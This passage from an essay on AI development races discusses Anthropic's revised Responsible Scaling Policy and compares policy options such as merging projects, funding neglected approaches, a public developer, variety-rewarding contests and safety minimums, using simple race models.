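The change is weaker evidence of a safety cut than the headlines implied. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. The old promise had an escape clause, which at first covered only extreme emergencies but from the policy's second version let Anthropic relax its protections if a rival reached the same capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic now plans for weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously,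 it planned for strong protections and allowed itself to weaken them if rivals were careless.

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about Anthropic's new policy. They became more positive because it requires regular public reports on risk, and because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would probably break. They still worried that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies since 2023.

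In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying if it has a model that could do the work of large teams of top researchers and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It would delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Similarly, the leader's safety level in the 2013 race model rises with its lead. Anthropic's commitment may never take effect, because the top models are only a few index points apart.

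Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own protections don't yet match theirs. A shared approach could make this promise easier to keep, because engineers can judge a rival's protections more easily when they work on a similar system. It could also help with a weaker promise to make a significant effort to adopt any rival's better protection that costs Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. A tool designed for another kind of network might cost much more to adapt. These points about a shared approach are inferences. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the appendix.

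In this episode, Anthropic cited competition as its reason for weakening a future commitment. The episode doesn't show whether the similarity of the companies' approaches contributed, because Anthropic would have had the same reason to worry about a reckless rival with a completely different approach.

### Merging projects

Policies aimed at such races can change how many teams compete, how similar they are and how much they gain by finishing first. The table compares five options.

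| Policy | Number of teams | Similarity of approaches | Advantage of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge projects | Falls | May rise or fall | Probably grows |
| Fund neglected approaches | Rises only if new teams enter | Falls | Unchanged |
| Create a cautious public developer | Rises by one | Depends on its approach | Shrinks if it shares the benefits |
| Hold contests that reward clear wins | Unchanged or rises | Falls | Small for narrow wins, large for clear ones |
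| Set a safety minimum for every approach | May fall if compliance is expensive | Unchanged if the rule favours no approach | Unchanged |

Merging the Western AGI projects would remove the races between them. Forethought doubts that this would matter as much as it seems, because teams inside one project might still race each other and regulation could restrain separate projects. Competition can also encourage safety, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers who want safe products.

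Merging American projects into one would have an uncertain effect on a race with China. The combined project might use its pooled computing power to build a longer lead, giving it time to slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a large project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

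In the earlier example of two fully hostile teams using the same approach, the risk of disaster was 50% if one team had a fixed advantage of 0.5 and 100% if neither had an advantage. A Chinese merger that closed the gap could therefore undo the benefit of the American merger.

A merger of AI developers could keep or reduce the variety of technical approaches, depending on its managers. They could give each former competitor a different approach, or they could put all their resources into the approach that looked best and close the rest. The second choice would leave nobody pursuing an alternative that could prove them wrong. That is a technical reason for concern, in addition to Forethought's main objection that a single project would have too much power.

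The effect of a merger on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target. If a rival stole its models, the merger would lose its main benefit, because the rival would then be using the same approach and be nearly as far along.

### Paying for neglected approaches

A government could directly fund the variety of technical approaches that competing companies tend not to provide. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from continued work on an alternative.

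The payment may not need to be large compared with the prize. In the two-team example, a team that moves to approach B when B works 30% of the time gives up 0.025 of the prize. A slightly larger subsidy would persuade one team to move, and the chance that anyone succeeds would rise from 50% to 65%. The other team would still prefer A, where it would now have no rival. But if the prize were worth $1 trillion, 0.025 of it would be $25 billion, far more than the newcomers have raised. (This is a worked extension.)

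Klinger and colleagues see a case for public action but warn of difficulties with information, incentives and scale. Officials may not be able to tell a promising approach that investors have overlooked from a bad one they were right to reject. Officials would also have to avoid adding a competitor to the race or speeding up an unusually hazardous approach.

### A cautious public developer

A government could build AI itself and put safety first, instead of paying others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that such a project can reduce the danger even though it adds a competitor. The project's technical approach affects how much pressure it puts on private companies.

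In the testing model, a team with one rival on the same approach tests to 67% safety. Suppose a public developer joins on that approach and would release its system as quickly as the private rival. The team would now test to only 50%. If the public developer instead chose an independent approach with a one-in-five chance of working, the team would test to 63%. A public developer on the shared approach could avoid this harm by convincing companies that it would not release anything until it had completed a long period of testing. (This too is a worked extension.)

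A public developer that licensed its system to everyone could also give companies less reason to fear losing the race, since losing to a rival that kept all the profits would hurt them more. If the public developer used the same approach as the companies, they could adopt the safety methods it developed. With a different approach, it would offer less immediate help but could keep a serious alternative ready in case the common approach proved dangerous.

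### Contests that reward being different

An ordinary contest with a fixed prize can push competitors toward similar designs. Suppose the ideal design lies somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely, and the entrant closer to it wins. If two entrants start at 0.25 and 0.75, the better design is on average 0.125 away from the ideal. But the first entrant could win 60% of the time, instead of half, by moving to 0.45. Its rival has the same incentive to move inward, so both end up at 0.5, and the average distance doubles to 0.25.

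In *Inducing Variety*, Letina and Schmutzler (2019) studied how a buyer can encourage suppliers to try different approaches. In the best contest for the buyer, each supplier can ask for either a low price or a high one. A supplier whose innovation is much better than its rival's can win at the high price, so each supplier has a reason to try an approach that might turn out far better.

The line example shows why paying for clear wins helps. If the winner's payment equals the amount by which its design is better, neither entrant gains by moving away from 0.25 or 0.75. Such a payment also weakens the motive for a safety cut, because turning a narrow defeat into a narrow victory earns almost nothing. An entrant could still cut safety to enlarge a victory, so the judges would have to count safety as part of quality. (This is a worked extension.)

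Governments could use contests of this kind to buy AI systems or safety tools. They could not easily apply this format to the main race, because customers, investors and armed forces decide what the winner gets.

### A safety minimum for every approach

A binding minimum doesn't require anyone to predict which approach will win. It stops companies from gaining time by testing less than the rule requires, as regulators' requirements did in the vaccine race. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund think the company's own reasoning obliges it to campaign harder for such rules.

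It is difficult to write a rule that treats all approaches alike. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold suits models that get most of their ability from large training runs, but a developer could stay below it with an approach that does more of its computing while people are using the system, even if the result were just as dangerous.

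In the two-team example, suppose a rule requires long tests on approach A but overlooks B, so that a team on B always finishes first when both approaches work. With B's chance of working at 30%, both teams would normally stay on A. Under the rule, a team that switched to B would expect 0.30 of the prize instead of 0.25, so one of them would switch. The rule would create variety, but by moving a team to the approach that nobody had to test. (This is a worked extension.)

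A rule can also steer developers toward the current approach by protecting it from competition. If a regulator required companies to monitor their models' written reasoning, a developer whose system reasons in internal vectors could not comply, even if it had another reliable way to check the system.

To avoid both problems, Anthropic recommends requiring a strong argument that the risk is low instead of a fixed list of controls. This standard can apply to any approach, but Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as good evidence. It therefore wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that they don't compete by accepting weaker ones. Even a neutral standard would favour transformers at first, because researchers have built most of their tools for understanding AI around them. A regulator could reduce this advantage by paying for tests of unfamiliar approaches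 before they are ready for release.
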